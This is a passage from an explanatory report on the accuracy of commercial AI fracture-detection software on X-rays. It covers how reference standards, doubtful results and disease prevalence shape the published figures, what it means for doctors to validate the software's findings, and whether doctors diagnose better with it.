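The largest study has the highest figures. *Performance of a complete AI radiographic suite across 258,373 X-rays* reports a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 96.4% for AZtrauma, the part of Rayvolve that reads bone X-rays. According to a press release on the study in Business News This Week (2026), 195,706 of the examinations were of bones and joints, and most of the rest were chest X-rays. The senior author is the chief medical officer of SimonMed, an American imaging chain that chose AZmed as its AI partner in 2023.

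In Munich, Rayvolve's sensitivity for fractures was 18 percentage points lower than AZmed's figure. The two are not strictly comparable because AZmed's figure covers trauma findings overall, but including dislocations and effusions is unlikely to have raised it.

Old fractures explain only a little of the gap. Luiken and colleagues report each product's area under the curve (AUC), which for a yes-or-no result equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. For acute fractures alone, the three products had AUCs between 84.8% and 87.8%. The same average in the AZmed study is 96.9%.

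The reference standard probably explains more. In the AZmed study, two readers marked each X-ray and a third decided when they disagreed. Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues (2026) describe the same arrangement in detail in *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, a smaller study that AZmed paid for. Their readers had no CT or MRI scans, patient history or follow-up. If the readers could not see a fracture on the X-ray, the study counted it as absent, so the software was not marked down for missing it. In the Munich study, a CT scan could reveal such a fracture.

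The figures also depend on how a study counts "doubtful" results. In a Madrid study, software from the French company Milvue had a sensitivity of 95.8% and a specificity of 97.6% for fractures, but these figures exclude 58 doubtful results, 15 of them in patients who had a fracture. The published percentages imply 134 fractures in all, so the figures can be recalculated with the doubtful results included. Sensitivity is about 96% and specificity 91% if the doubtful results count as positive, or 85% and 98% if they count as negative.

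Other products' sensitivity also falls when doubtful results are counted as negative. *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* reports that this lowered BoneView's sensitivity for children's lower-leg fractures from 91.8% to 85.9%, and RBfracture's by 8 points. Sultan and colleagues counted doubtful results as positive and found a specificity of only 85–87% for acute fractures, dislocations and effusions, about ten points below the figure in the larger AZmed study.

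Funding is a reason for caution, but it does not predict the result. The Madrid researchers had no commercial relationship with Milvue and reported almost 96%, whereas the three-hospital study, which had Radiobotics staff on its protocol, reported 80–86%. Sultan and colleagues cite the larger AZmed study as independent confirmation of theirs, but SimonMed's partnership with AZmed makes that independence questionable.

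| Setting | Product | Sample | Diagnosis taken as true | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, Berlin, Rotterdam | RBfracture | 1,500 patients | Expert readers with notes and any CT or MRI | 80–86% | 93–96% |
| Seven Danish hospitals | A commercial detector | 2,783 patients | Clinical report | 89% | 88% |
| Kettering | RBfracture | 2,054 examinations | Radiologist's report | 90% | 96% |
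| Munich | Rayvolve | 1,037 patients | Radiologist's report, CT where available | 79.5% | 90.3% |
| Munich | BoneView | Same patients | Same | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Munich | RBfracture | Same patients | Same | 60.9% | 93.6% |
| Madrid | Milvue | 792 patients, doubtful results left out | Senior radiologist | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| 26 countries | Rayvolve (all trauma findings) | 195,706 examinations | Two readers and an adjudicator | 97.4% | 96.4% |

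The products also change between versions. Kettering tested version 2.1.0 of RBfracture, and Sultan and colleagues tested version 7.0.0 of Rayvolve. *AI in diagnostic radiology* (2026) compares two versions of one fracture detector because an update can alter its accuracy. A hospital that buys the current version may therefore have no published accuracy figure for it.

### When the radiologist's report counts as the truth

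Several of these studies use the radiologist's report as the reference standard. This is cheap and lets researchers include thousands of ordinary patients, but "sensitivity" then means the share of *reported* fractures that the software finds.

The effect depends on whether the software and the radiologist miss the same fractures. Suppose 100 patients have a fracture and the radiologist reports 85 of them. The software finds 80 of those 85, but only five of the 15 that the radiologist missed, because those are the difficult ones. Its true sensitivity is 85%, but measured against the report it is 94% (80 out of 85), and the five extra fractures count as false alarms. If the software had found the same proportion of both groups, its measured sensitivity would have matched its true sensitivity. The Nijmegen records showed that doctors tend to miss the same fractures as each other, and the Kettering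 errors suggest that software tends to miss them too.

In Kettering, musculoskeletal radiologists reviewed every case in which the software and the report disagreed. Reviewing only these cases corrects some errors but doesn't catch fractures that both missed, so it tends to make the software look more accurate than it is.

Sensitivity measured against radiologists' reports is most misleading where those reports are least reliable. Huang and colleagues cite estimates that radiologists may detect as few as 15% of rib fractures on chest X-rays. The Taipei detector's 74.5% sensitivity was measured against such reports, so its true sensitivity could be far lower.

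A better reference standard can also show that software detects more than a comparison with the reports would suggest. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes a test that included 189 hip fractures that were negative or unclear on X-ray but confirmed by CT or MRI. The model detected 94.7% of them, compared with 86.2% for radiologists and 68.8% for emergency doctors.

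The software's accuracy is also harder to measure once a hospital uses it routinely. If the radiologist sees the software's box before writing the report, the report is no longer an independent check on the box, and the two will agree more often than they would if the radiologist had not seen it.

### Dislocations and effusions

Fracture software is generally much less reliable for dislocations and joint effusions than for fractures. Silva Afonso, Gallardo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of an artificial intelligence-assisted system*, tested BoneView on 261 randomly chosen bone X-rays from an emergency department in Alicante, Spain. Three radiologists agreed on the true diagnosis, using further scans or clinical information when needed. BoneView found 87.5% of fractures, 60% of dislocations and 25% of effusions.

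An expert radiologist in the same study found 77.1% of the fractures. Both percentages are consistent with a total of 48 fractures, of which BoneView would have found 42 and the radiologist 37. A difference of five patients is weak evidence that the software detects fractures better than the radiologist. The figures for dislocations and effusions are probably based on even fewer patients.

The Madrid study had a similar result for dislocations. Milvue's software found seven of 20 (35%), while a first-year radiology resident found 78%. The software missed every dislocation of the acromioclavicular joint, where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade. In Munich, the AUC for dislocations was 54.5% for BoneView and 61.9% for Rayvolve, where 50% is no better than guessing. If specificity was close to 100%, as it was in Madrid, these values mean that BoneView found roughly 9% of dislocations and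 Rayvolve 24%.

It is less clear why dislocations are so hard for the software to detect. They are rare, so there are fewer examples to train on, and they have no fracture line. The sign is that one bone is out of position relative to another, and at the acromioclavicular joint the shift may be slight. Doctors can often find a dislocation by examining the patient, so some of these misses would matter less in practice.

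The evidence on effusions conflicts. Milvue's software correctly flagged all six elbow effusions on which it gave a definite answer, but with only six patients, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. In the Munich study, the three products had AUCs of 58–74%. Sultan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.8% for Rayvolve, again measured against the judgment of readers who saw only the X-rays.

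A product's approved use can be narrower than its list of findings suggests. According to Innolitics, the US clearance for Rayvolve covers dislocation detection only at the shoulder, elbow and hand, and effusion detection only on images of the elbow, forearm and arm. The absence of a dislocation box on an ankle X-ray would therefore not be evidence that the ankle isn't dislocated.

### Tumours and metastases

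AZmed again has the best recent figures for tumours on ordinary X-rays. Sultan and colleagues report an AUC of 99.2% and a specificity of 96.1% for "focal bone lesions", a category that covers any localised abnormality from a harmless cyst to a cancer. No biopsy or CT scan confirmed the lesions, so the study measures agreement with readers about whether a lesion is visible. Most missed lesions were under 5 millimetres or in crowded areas such as the pelvis.

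When lesions are rare, even software with AZmed's specificity of 96.1% produces many false alarms. In Madrid, 1.9% of emergency patients had a focal lesion, nearly all benign. At that rate, the software would raise about 38 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Even if it found all 19 lesions, only about a third of its positive results would be correct. Milvue's software had no category for lesions, so it could not have marked the tumour in the one Madrid patient with a femur fracture caused by a metastasis.

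Bone metastases are hard to see even on CT, which shows far more detail than an X-ray. Researchers at the Boramae Medical Center in Seoul trained a research model on 502 chest and abdominal CT scans with 4,999 bone metastases, according to Jang in the newspaper Sports Chosun. On scans from a separate hospital, the model found 41.8% of metastases. Radiology residents found 39.4% and musculoskeletal specialists 43.8%, differences that could be due to chance. About 80% of the model's marks were correct, compared with 67% of the doctors'.

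These percentages refer to individual metastases. If a patient has ten and the software marks four, it still correctly warns of cancer in the bones, although the doctor may underestimate its extent.

The model's measured sensitivity depended on the reference standard. The researchers used MRI and PET/CT, a scan that shows active tissue, to identify metastases that CT barely shows. When they counted only metastases clearly visible on CT, sensitivity rose from 41.8% to 53.6%. A study that used CT alone as its standard would have reported the higher figure.

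### A chatbot on wrist X-rays

General-purpose chatbots are a different kind of software from the detectors above, and their results do not apply to those detectors. A study in *Emergency Radiology* in October 2026 tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 396 front-view wrist X-rays from a public Stanford collection. Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026) reports that the researchers showed each image in a separate conversation, without a side view, history or examples, and asked one yes-or-no question about a fracture. Two orthopaedic surgeons had agreed on the true diagnosis.

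GPT-5's output was unclear for 26 images, which the researchers excluded. In the remaining images, it missed 83 of the 170 fractures (51.2% sensitivity) and wrongly identified a fracture in 59 of the 200 normal images (70.5% specificity). The researchers limit their conclusion to this version of the model, this question and this part of the body. A different prompt or a second view might have improved the results.

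GPT-5 was also no longer a current model by then. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* covers a test of 16 models, several of them newer, on 200 radiology cases of many kinds. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, came close to the radiologists in accuracy. But on a score that also penalised confident mistakes, the radiologists got 989 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. Neither result shows how well a current chatbot would read images of a broken wrist.

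### What a negative result is worth

How impressive Aragón's negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.6% is depends on how common fractures are among its patients. If $p$ is the share of patients with a fracture, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

$$\text{NPV} = \frac{c(1-p)}{c(1-p) + (1-s)p}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of patients whom the software correctly calls negative. The bottom is that share plus the share of patients whose fracture it missed. The table applies this formula to 1,000 patients and software with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95%.

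| | 10% have a fracture | 44% have a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found | 93 | 409 |
| Fractures missed | 7 | 31 |
| Correct negative results | 855 | 532 |
| False alarms | 45 | 28 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 93.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.2% | 94.5% |

With the same software, about 1 in 120 negative results is wrong in one column and about 1 in 18 in the other.

For this software to reach a negative predictive value of 99.5%, no more than about 6% of patients could have a fracture. The share was 17% in Madrid, 27% in Kettering and 34% in the Danish hospitals. Aragón's figure is possible because the region runs the software on nearly all bone X-rays, presumably including many for arthritis or check-ups. But if only 5% of patients have a fracture, a program that labels every X-ray normal already has a negative predictive value of 95%. The Taipei detector missed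 a quarter of the reported rib fractures and still reached 99.2%, because only 2.8% of patients had one.

At Kettering's fracture rate of 27%, software with a specificity of 95% would need a sensitivity of almost 99% to reach a negative predictive value of 99.5%. Even the figures in AZmed's largest study would give only 99.0%. The detector in *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (2026) had a sensitivity of 99% and would just reach 99.5%, but its specificity was 73%, so it would flag more than a quarter of the patients without a fracture.

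Researchers, too, can misjudge how well the software rules out disease. Sultan and colleagues explain that some of their positive predictive values were low because the conditions were rare, yet they present negative predictive values above 99.1% as proof that the software can rule disease out. The same rarity raises negative predictive values. Morton reports in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* that the Munich team recommended RBfracture for ruling out fractures because of its high specificity, but ruling out requires high sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 60.9% and fractures in 29.6% of patients, about 15% of RBfracture's negative results would be wrong.

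An average over all patients is also a poor guide to the risk for one with clear symptoms. Suppose a doctor examines a swollen, tender wrist and puts the chance of a fracture at 50%. After a negative result from the software in the table, the chance is still 7%, or 21% if the sensitivity for wrists is 75%, as at one of the three European hospitals.

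## What it means to validate a pre-diagnosis

Aragón's health department relies on radiologists to validate the software's findings, and public support for such software seems to depend on this kind of check. In polling for the Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, 80% of respondents supported some use of AI in radiology with sufficient clinical oversight. But oversight could mean anything from searching the whole image to clicking "confirm".

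### Checking, signing, agreeing and auditing

Validating a pre-diagnosis means that the doctor checks it against the image and the patient. The doctor has to examine the whole image, because a fracture the software missed has no box around it, and consider where the patient is sore and how the accident happened. The doctor must also be able to overrule the result.

Signing the report is separate from validating the pre-diagnosis. A signature puts the report in the patient's record and shows who is responsible for it, but it doesn't show that anyone compared the pre-diagnosis with the image. A doctor can also validate without signing. For example, an emergency doctor who studies the X-ray, presses on the wrist and overrules the software has validated the pre-diagnosis, even if a radiologist signs the report two days later.

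Agreement doesn't prove that the doctor checked the image either. A doctor may agree with a negative result after searching the image and finding nothing, or after only reading the word "negative". In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with an AI result in view. Sometimes they changed the category of suspicion because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, which the study describes as possible "passive reassurance". An agreement rate doesn't distinguish this reassurance from a real second look.

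An audit takes place afterwards and covers many patients. For example, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI service compares radiologists' reports with the software's output to measure how well the software performs. An audit might show that a product often misses scaphoid fractures. That finding would help future patients, but the patients in the audit have already had their treatment.

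"Validation" can also have a weaker meaning. In *The legal regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union*, Morales Santos, Lojo Lendoiro and colleagues (2024) compare the doctor's role in a fully automated system to "validation" in blood testing, where staff release a machine's results. They call the fuller check "oversight" and admit that this term is vague too.

### When the doctor sees the output

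The errors a doctor can catch depend partly on when the software's output appears. In a *second-reader* arrangement, the doctor reaches a conclusion from the unmarked image before opening the output. The doctor has then already searched for fractures the software may have missed, and can go back to any box the software marked and judge whether it is a false alarm. Fractures that both missed stay hidden. The doctor may also abandon a correct conclusion after seeing a wrong result, but someone can discover this later if the system recorded the first conclusion. Glinkowski and colleagues favour a structured second-reader arrangement for fractures. It takes extra time because the doctor has to return to the image.

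With *concurrent reading*, the boxes are visible from the start. False alarms are still fairly easy to catch because the box shows the doctor where to look. Misses are harder to catch because the doctor has to search the unmarked parts of the image after the boxes have drawn attention elsewhere. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives an example from breast imaging. A radiologist and an AI tool both identify a suspicious mass, the radiologist stops searching, and nobody notices a cluster of suspicious calcium deposits in the other breast.

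The draft second edition of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* would require the software to finish before a person starts reading. This would prevent results from arriving too late, as they often did in Kolding and Vejle, but it would also make concurrent reading the likely default. For trainees, the draft recommends marks that the system can hide until they have formed their own view. It warns of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Specialists can presumably anchor too, but the draft doesn't recommend hideable marks for them.

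Software can also sort the cases before any doctor reads them. If it only changes the order of the queue, a doctor still reads every image and can catch every type of error, though perhaps too late. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a hypothetical child with bleeding in the brain. The hospital's sorting tool was not approved for children, so it did not move the scan up the queue, and the report came several hours late. The radiographer had noticed the bleed but told nobody, assuming that the tool would flag it, so the software had weakened a human check that worked before.

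Morales Santos and colleagues describe a stronger form of sorting, in which radiologists see only positive and uncertain results and the system issues normal reports by itself. Nobody validates the negative results, so no doctor can catch a missed fracture before the report goes out. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* discusses a more cautious design for prostate scans, which sends uncertain cases to manual review. That review helps only if the software's errors fall among the cases it classes as uncertain.

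Finally, the software may show its output *only on request*. A wrong result then cannot influence a doctor who never opens it. But doctors will mostly ask for help when they are unsure, so the software will rarely correct a doctor who is confident and wrong. The resident who missed several abnormalities in one ankle might never have opened the output.

### The safety argument and its premises

The usual argument that software errors will not harm patients has four premises:

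1. The doctor can recognise the software's errors.
2. The doctor examines the image independently.
3. The doctor has enough time to do so.
4. The check comes before anyone acts on the output.

Even if all of these premises hold, some of the software's errors may still reach the patient, because a doctor who can recognise an error will sometimes overlook it. The argument's conclusion that none will is therefore a little too strong. Each premise also needs a different kind of evidence.

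Researchers can test whether doctors recognise the software's errors by showing them images it got wrong and counting how many of the errors they correct. They would have to test specialists and emergency staff separately. It is harder to observe whether doctors judge the images independently of the software. One approach is to have them read the same images with a correct result, a wrong result and no result, and see whether their answers change. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a related experiment on mammograms, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

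A hospital could record how long each image stays open and whether doctors correct fewer errors as their hourly workload rises. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), a statement for the European Society of Radiology (ESR), calls for research on mental load to find the thresholds at which oversight stops being effective. Until that research is done, any limit on the number of studies per hour is a guess.

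A hospital can see whether the radiologist's check comes early enough by comparing the times when the AI output appeared, staff decided on treatment, and the radiologist reported. The Royal College of Radiologists also suggests auditing emergency notes written before the radiologist's report. Its example concerns collapsed lungs, but hospitals can adapt the method to fractures.

Suppose the patient with the swollen wrist arrives at 11 PM on a Friday with a hairline fracture. The emergency doctor is unsure, takes the software's negative result as confirmation that nothing is broken, and sends her home with a bandage. On the schedule in Nijmegen, the review meeting would not cover her X-ray until Monday, and the radiologist might report even later. Both may find the fracture, but by then she has gone at least a weekend without a cast. Even a radiologist who validates the pre-diagnosis properly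 does so too late to keep the software's error from affecting her care on Friday night.

*Clinical AI in Radiology* defines human-in-the-loop oversight as professionals reviewing outputs, and correcting them when necessary, before they influence care. By this definition, the radiologist was not overseeing the output that guided the patient's treatment. The Royal College's draft recommends moving a patient up the radiologist's queue when software detects something critical. That would not have helped here, because a negative result triggers no alert.

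The emergency doctor's reading comes before treatment, so it could serve as the check the argument needs, but only if the emergency doctor can also recognise the software's errors and has time to search the image independently. The argument sounds convincing partly because "the doctor" can mean a radiologist when discussing expertise and an emergency doctor when discussing timing. At night these are usually two people, so each of the four premises may be true of one of them without all four being true of either.

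### The arithmetic of two checks

Two imperfect readers can still miss far fewer fractures than one. Suppose the doctor misses 10% of fractures and the software misses 7%. This is slightly optimistic for the software, since meta-analyses summarised by Elbahi, Muhammed and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Fracture Diagnosis on Radiographs*, put average sensitivity at 91–92%. The share that both miss is

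$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{doctor misses}) \times P(\text{software misses} \mid \text{doctor misses})$$

The last term is the software's miss rate among the fractures that the doctor missed. If the doctor and the software make their errors independently, this rate is the same 7% as for all fractures, and together they miss 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007, or 0.7%, of fractures. Of 1,000 fractures, the doctor alone would miss 100, and the doctor with the software would miss seven. The calculation assumes that the doctor accepts every correct flag.

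The doctor's and the software's errors are unlikely to be independent, because both tend to miss subtle fractures. In Nijmegen, radiologists missed 32.5% of the fractures that emergency doctors had missed. If software missed the same share of those fractures, the two together would miss 3.25% of all fractures, more than four times the figure for independent errors. In the worst case, the doctor also misses every fracture the software misses, and 7% remain undetected. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology (2026)* uses the term "diagnostic complementarity" in explaining when a doctor and software together can outperform either alone. In this calculation, their accuracy matters less than whether they miss fractures in different patients.

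By contrast, false alarms increase when the doctor accepts every flag from the software. If the doctor and the software each have a specificity of 95% and their errors are independent, only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of patients without a fracture are correctly reported as negative. The table applies these figures to 1,000 emergency patients, 200 of whom have a fracture.

| | Fractures missed | False alarms |
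|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 20 | 40 |
| With software, independent errors, doctor accepts every flag | 1 | 78 |
| With software, which misses a third of the fractures the doctor misses; doctor accepts every flag | 7 | 78 |
| With software, independent errors, doctor rejects half of the extra false flags and a fifth of the correct flags on missed fractures | 5 | 59 |

In the second row, a doctor who accepts every flag finds almost all the fractures but nearly doubles the false alarms. Rejecting some flags reduces the false alarms but also discards a few real fractures the software found. The false-alarm figures would be smaller if the doctor and the software made the same errors on normal images, because a growth plate or worn joint that both mistook for a fracture would count only once.

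All four rows are also based on the assumption that the doctor searches as well with the software as without it. If a negative result makes the doctor search less carefully, the 10% miss rate rises and the benefit shrinks.

### Four cases

The easiest error to correct is a box over a harmless extra bone, like the one at the ankle in Budapest. The doctor recognises the bone, presses on the ankle to see whether it is sore there, and rejects the result. A junior doctor who doesn't recognise it may put the patient in a boot for a few days. Even here, checking only the box is not enough, because there could be a real fracture elsewhere in the ankle.

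A correct negative result can still mislead if the image shows an abnormality that the software doesn't check for. Suppose an X-ray of the thigh shows a tumour but no fracture, and the software, like Milvue's in Madrid, has no category for tumours. A doctor who agrees that there is no fracture is right, but has not validated the pre-diagnosis unless they also checked the rest of the image. It therefore helps to know which abnormalities the software evaluated. The Royal College's draft would require every result to list them, along with the software's sensitivity and specificity for each. A negative result would then read more like "no fracture, dislocation or effusion found".

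If a radiologist confirms sixty negative studies in an hour, each gets one minute, including the time to open two or three images, read the request and sign. An experienced radiologist may manage this for a normal finger, but probably not for sixty varied examinations in a row. If 99.6% of negative results are correct, as in Aragón's figure, a radiologist who confirmed all of them without looking would make an error about once in 250 studies, or roughly every four hours at that pace. The signatures and near-perfect agreement would look the same as a careful colleague's, so the hospital would need viewing times or a test with known errors to tell the two apart.

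An emergency doctor with no radiologist on site can validate a pre-diagnosis, because validation does not require a specialist's signature. The doctor can also examine the patient, which a remote radiologist cannot. However, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that only people who can accurately judge the output use the technology, and it defines a qualified user as a licensed practitioner able to interpret the images without AI. Some emergency doctors can do this for most limb fractures, while others rely on the software because they cannot. Glinkowski and colleagues report that less experienced readers usually benefit most from the software, so the staff it helps most may also be the least able to catch its errors. Medical students and trauma nurses make initial readings in Kolding and Vejle, but they fall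 outside the definition of validation used here, so a doctor would still have to check the image.

### What professional guidance recommends

The guidance differs in status. The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its council had approved the practice parameter at its annual meeting, though it describes the parameter as educational and not as a legal standard. The Royal College's monitoring guidance is final, but its workflow document is still a draft. The Spanish Society of Medical Radiology (SERAM) does not seem to have issued a comparable guideline in 2025 or 2026. Morales Santos and colleagues published their article in its journal, *Radiología*, but wrote it in 2023.

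There is broad agreement about who should check the software's results. Kotter and colleagues want whoever oversees the software to be trained in the task it performs, which for interpreting images may mean a radiologist. The Royal College adds that staff should learn when to question or override a result, ideally by practising on wrong results away from patients. Such practice seems more useful than a general warning that software makes errors, because doctors would see typical misses by the product they use.

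The two colleges differ on when the AI output should enter the hospital's systems. The American college recommends against permanently storing or communicating it unless a qualified user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. The British college, in its draft, recommends that the output be in the picture archive before the radiologist starts. A hospital could perhaps satisfy both by showing the marks temporarily. The Danish emergency departments, which add a marked copy to the archive for staff to use straight away, would find it harder to follow the American advice.

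The guidance is less detailed on what to do when the software and the doctor disagree about a single patient. The American college asks hospitals to consider whether the doctor should report the software's output and any disagreement with it. Morales Santos and colleagues also want rules for recording the output, including when it is wrong, but note that justifying every rejected alert would add substantially to radiologists' work. In the prostate example, a user who finds a result inconsistent with the scan sends the case to a radiologist and records the reason.

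For a suspected fracture, the doctor can look at the marked area again, re-examine the patient and ask a senior colleague. If doubt remains, a CT or MRI scan may settle it. Two negative readings do not always rule out a fracture. Glinkowski and colleagues note that some barely displaced hip fractures need further imaging.

Hospitals can use disagreement between radiologists and the software, measured across many patients, as a warning sign. In the Royal College's example, a rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8% between two audits could prompt a review of the affected cases, ideally with an expert radiologist deciding who was right. The American college suggests tracking how often each doctor overrides the software, to find products that perform poorly or doctors who need training. A low override rate is hard to interpret because the software may be accurate or the doctor may have stopped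 checking it.

*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) presents recommendations agreed by a panel of 14 experts for the ESR. The panel recommends that hospitals collect performance data through a semi-automated system run by dedicated staff, instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer reports. That should reveal more errors, but reviewing only the cases where the doctor and the software disagree will never find a fracture that both missed. Finding those would also require the hospital to re-read a random sample of the images that both called normal.

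## Whether doctors diagnose better with the software

In experiments, doctors find more fractures when they can see the software's output, and inexperienced doctors seem to gain the most. The evidence from hospitals that use the software every day is much weaker. Studies from Budapest, Leipzig and Milan, all published in 2026, found improvements, but each was small enough to be due to chance.

### Reader studies

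Most of the experiments are *reader studies*. Researchers collect stored X-rays, establish the true diagnosis for each one and ask a group of doctors to interpret them all twice, once without the software and once with its output (an *assisted reading*). The two sessions are several weeks apart so that the doctors forget the images. Because the same doctors read the same images both times, differences in doctors' skill or in the difficulty of the cases can't explain a difference between the sessions. Researchers can therefore detect a fairly small effect with a few hundred X-rays.

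Guermazi and colleagues published an early study of BoneView in 2022. Its 24 readers, who ranged from radiologists to family physicians, interpreted 480 examinations, half of which showed a fracture, with at least a month between sessions. The software raised their average sensitivity from 64.8% to 75.2% without lowering specificity, and saved 6.3 seconds per case, according to the review *The implementation of artificial intelligence in upper extremity surgery*.

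Later studies found similar results. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) is a meta-analysis that pooled 17 studies comparing doctors with and without software. With the software, sensitivity rose from 73% to 87%, while specificity changed little, from 94% to 95%. At these rates, among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with a fracture, doctors would miss 26 fractures with the software instead of 54, and raise 40 false alarms instead of 48. Some of the studies used CT or MRI, but the gain in sensitivity on X-rays alone was similar, at 12 percentage points.

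Sensitivity rose by an average of 21 points for junior doctors and 10 for senior doctors. The margin of error for seniors runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 23, so it is unclear whether they improved. Zhang and colleagues report the difference between juniors and seniors as statistically significant, but this looks doubtful because the two margins overlap so much. It would make sense for juniors to gain more, since they miss more fractures without the software. Juniors using the software were still less accurate overall than seniors using it.

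A doctor using the software can be more accurate than either alone, even when the software is clearly less accurate than the doctor. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, studied children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. Repeated breaks leave the bones misshapen, which makes new fractures hard to recognise. Milvue had not trained its software specifically for the condition. Seven radiologists read 107 examinations of 48 children, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with the software's boxes. They classified 83.4% of the examinations correctly on their own and 90.7% with the software. The software alone was 74.8% accurate.

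About two-thirds of this improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the software, the average number of examinations a radiologist wrongly called positive fell from 9.9 to 4.7, and the number wrongly called negative fell from 7.9 to 5.3. But the radiologists marked only 77.1% of individual fractures with the software, compared with 79.9% without it. They were therefore better at deciding whether a child had any fracture but slightly worse at finding all of them.

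Pauling and colleagues gave the readers no clinical details or earlier images, although the two radiologists who set the reference standard had both. In a clinic, a radiologist could have dismissed some of the false alarms without software by checking an earlier X-ray. The readers also always did the assisted session second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

For hip fractures that have not shifted, Salzmann and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91.4% for radiologists and 99.0% for BoneView, both alone and combined with the radiologists. The radiologists' figure appears to exclude 22 fractures that they called doubtful. If those count as missed, the radiologists identified 160 of the 197 fractures, or 81.2%, which would mean the software had more room to help than the published percentages suggest. However, the combined figure is what one would expect if radiologists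 accepted every correct flag from the software, and doctors do not always do that.

### Why the gain may be smaller in a hospital

The gain in a reader study depends heavily on which fractures the researchers include. If many are subtle, doctors working alone will miss more of them, and the software has more chances to help. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* cites a BoneView study of 600 patients in which sensitivity rose by 8.7 points, but the researchers excluded X-rays that showed only obvious fractures.

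Suppose doctors find 98% of obvious fractures with or without the software, but the software raises the share of subtle fractures they find from 50% to 75%.

| | Half of the fractures are subtle | One in ten fractures is subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without the software | 74.0% | 93.2% |
| Sensitivity with the software | 86.5% | 95.7% |
| Gain (percentage points) | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The first column resembles the pooled results of the meta-analysis, and the second might resemble an ordinary emergency department. Neither the doctors' accuracy nor the software's differs between the two columns. A reader study can therefore measure the effect on difficult fractures correctly and still give a misleading idea of how many errors a hospital will avoid.

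Many studies also use equal numbers of patients with and without a fracture, although fractures are usually less common in emergency departments. A doctor who expects a fracture in half the images may search harder or accept a doubtful box more readily. Zhang and colleagues warn that such test sets may have inflated their pooled figures. Their statistical check found no clear difference in doctors' accuracy with the software between studies that selected patients this way and those that did not. But the check did not measure how much doctors improved, and with so few studies it could easily have missed an effect.

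Doctors in a reader study know that someone is counting their errors. They may also have to look at the software's output, as the radiologists in the brittle-bone study did before marking each image. Nobody enforces this in a busy emergency department, where staff may skip output that arrives late, as some did in Kolding and Vejle. Readers in a study also can't press on a sore wrist or ask a colleague, which might reveal some of the same fractures as the software. But they aren't reading at 3 AM between patients either, and if tired doctors miss more of the fractures that the software can detect, a reader study could underestimate the benefit at night.

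The reference standard can also favour the software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps to spot bone fractures in trauma patients* describes a study in which three radiologists raised their average sensitivity from 66% to 86% with BoneView. The researchers decided which fractures were real by a consensus that drew on the radiologists' readings and the software's results. Because the software helped to define the correct answer, radiologists who later followed it were more likely to be counted as right.

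This can't explain the whole gain, because the software also helped in a study with an independent reference standard. Gurabi and colleagues cite this study, by Jacques and colleagues, which used CT scans to establish which wrists and hands were broken. The software increased the radiologists' sensitivity, and specificity did not fall. Gurabi and colleagues also summarise a study by Prucker and colleagues that was closer to ordinary work, in which radiologists read new cases both with and without one of three commercial products. The radiologists read faster and felt more confident with the software, but did not find significantly more fractures.

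### Optional use in Budapest

Gurabi and colleagues studied how radiologists at Semmelweis University in Budapest performed when using BoneView was optional. They compared trauma X-rays from the first half of November 2023, before the radiologists had access, with X-rays from the first 13 days of February 2024, when the radiologists could see the software's output while reporting. In both periods, a radiologist in training interpreted the images first and a specialist verified the report. The radiologists reported 89.1% of fractures in November and 89.9% in February.

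A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Given the number of fractures, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but a gain of 13 points, the average in the meta-analysis, is very unlikely for these radiologists under this arrangement.

The software had a good chance to help radiologists find more fractures. In February, the patients had 567 fractures. The radiologists missed 57, all of which the software found, and the software missed 37, all of which the radiologists found. The table shows the results for both periods, with the first and fourth rows calculated from the published figures.

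| Fractures found by | November 2023, no access | February 2024, optional access |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 482 | 473 |
| Software only | 63 | 57 |
| Radiologists only | 71 | 37 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 621 | 567 |

If someone had reviewed every *discordance* (a case in which the software and the radiologist disagreed) and always decided correctly, the hospital would have found all 567 fractures in February instead of 510. In November, it would have found 616 of 621.

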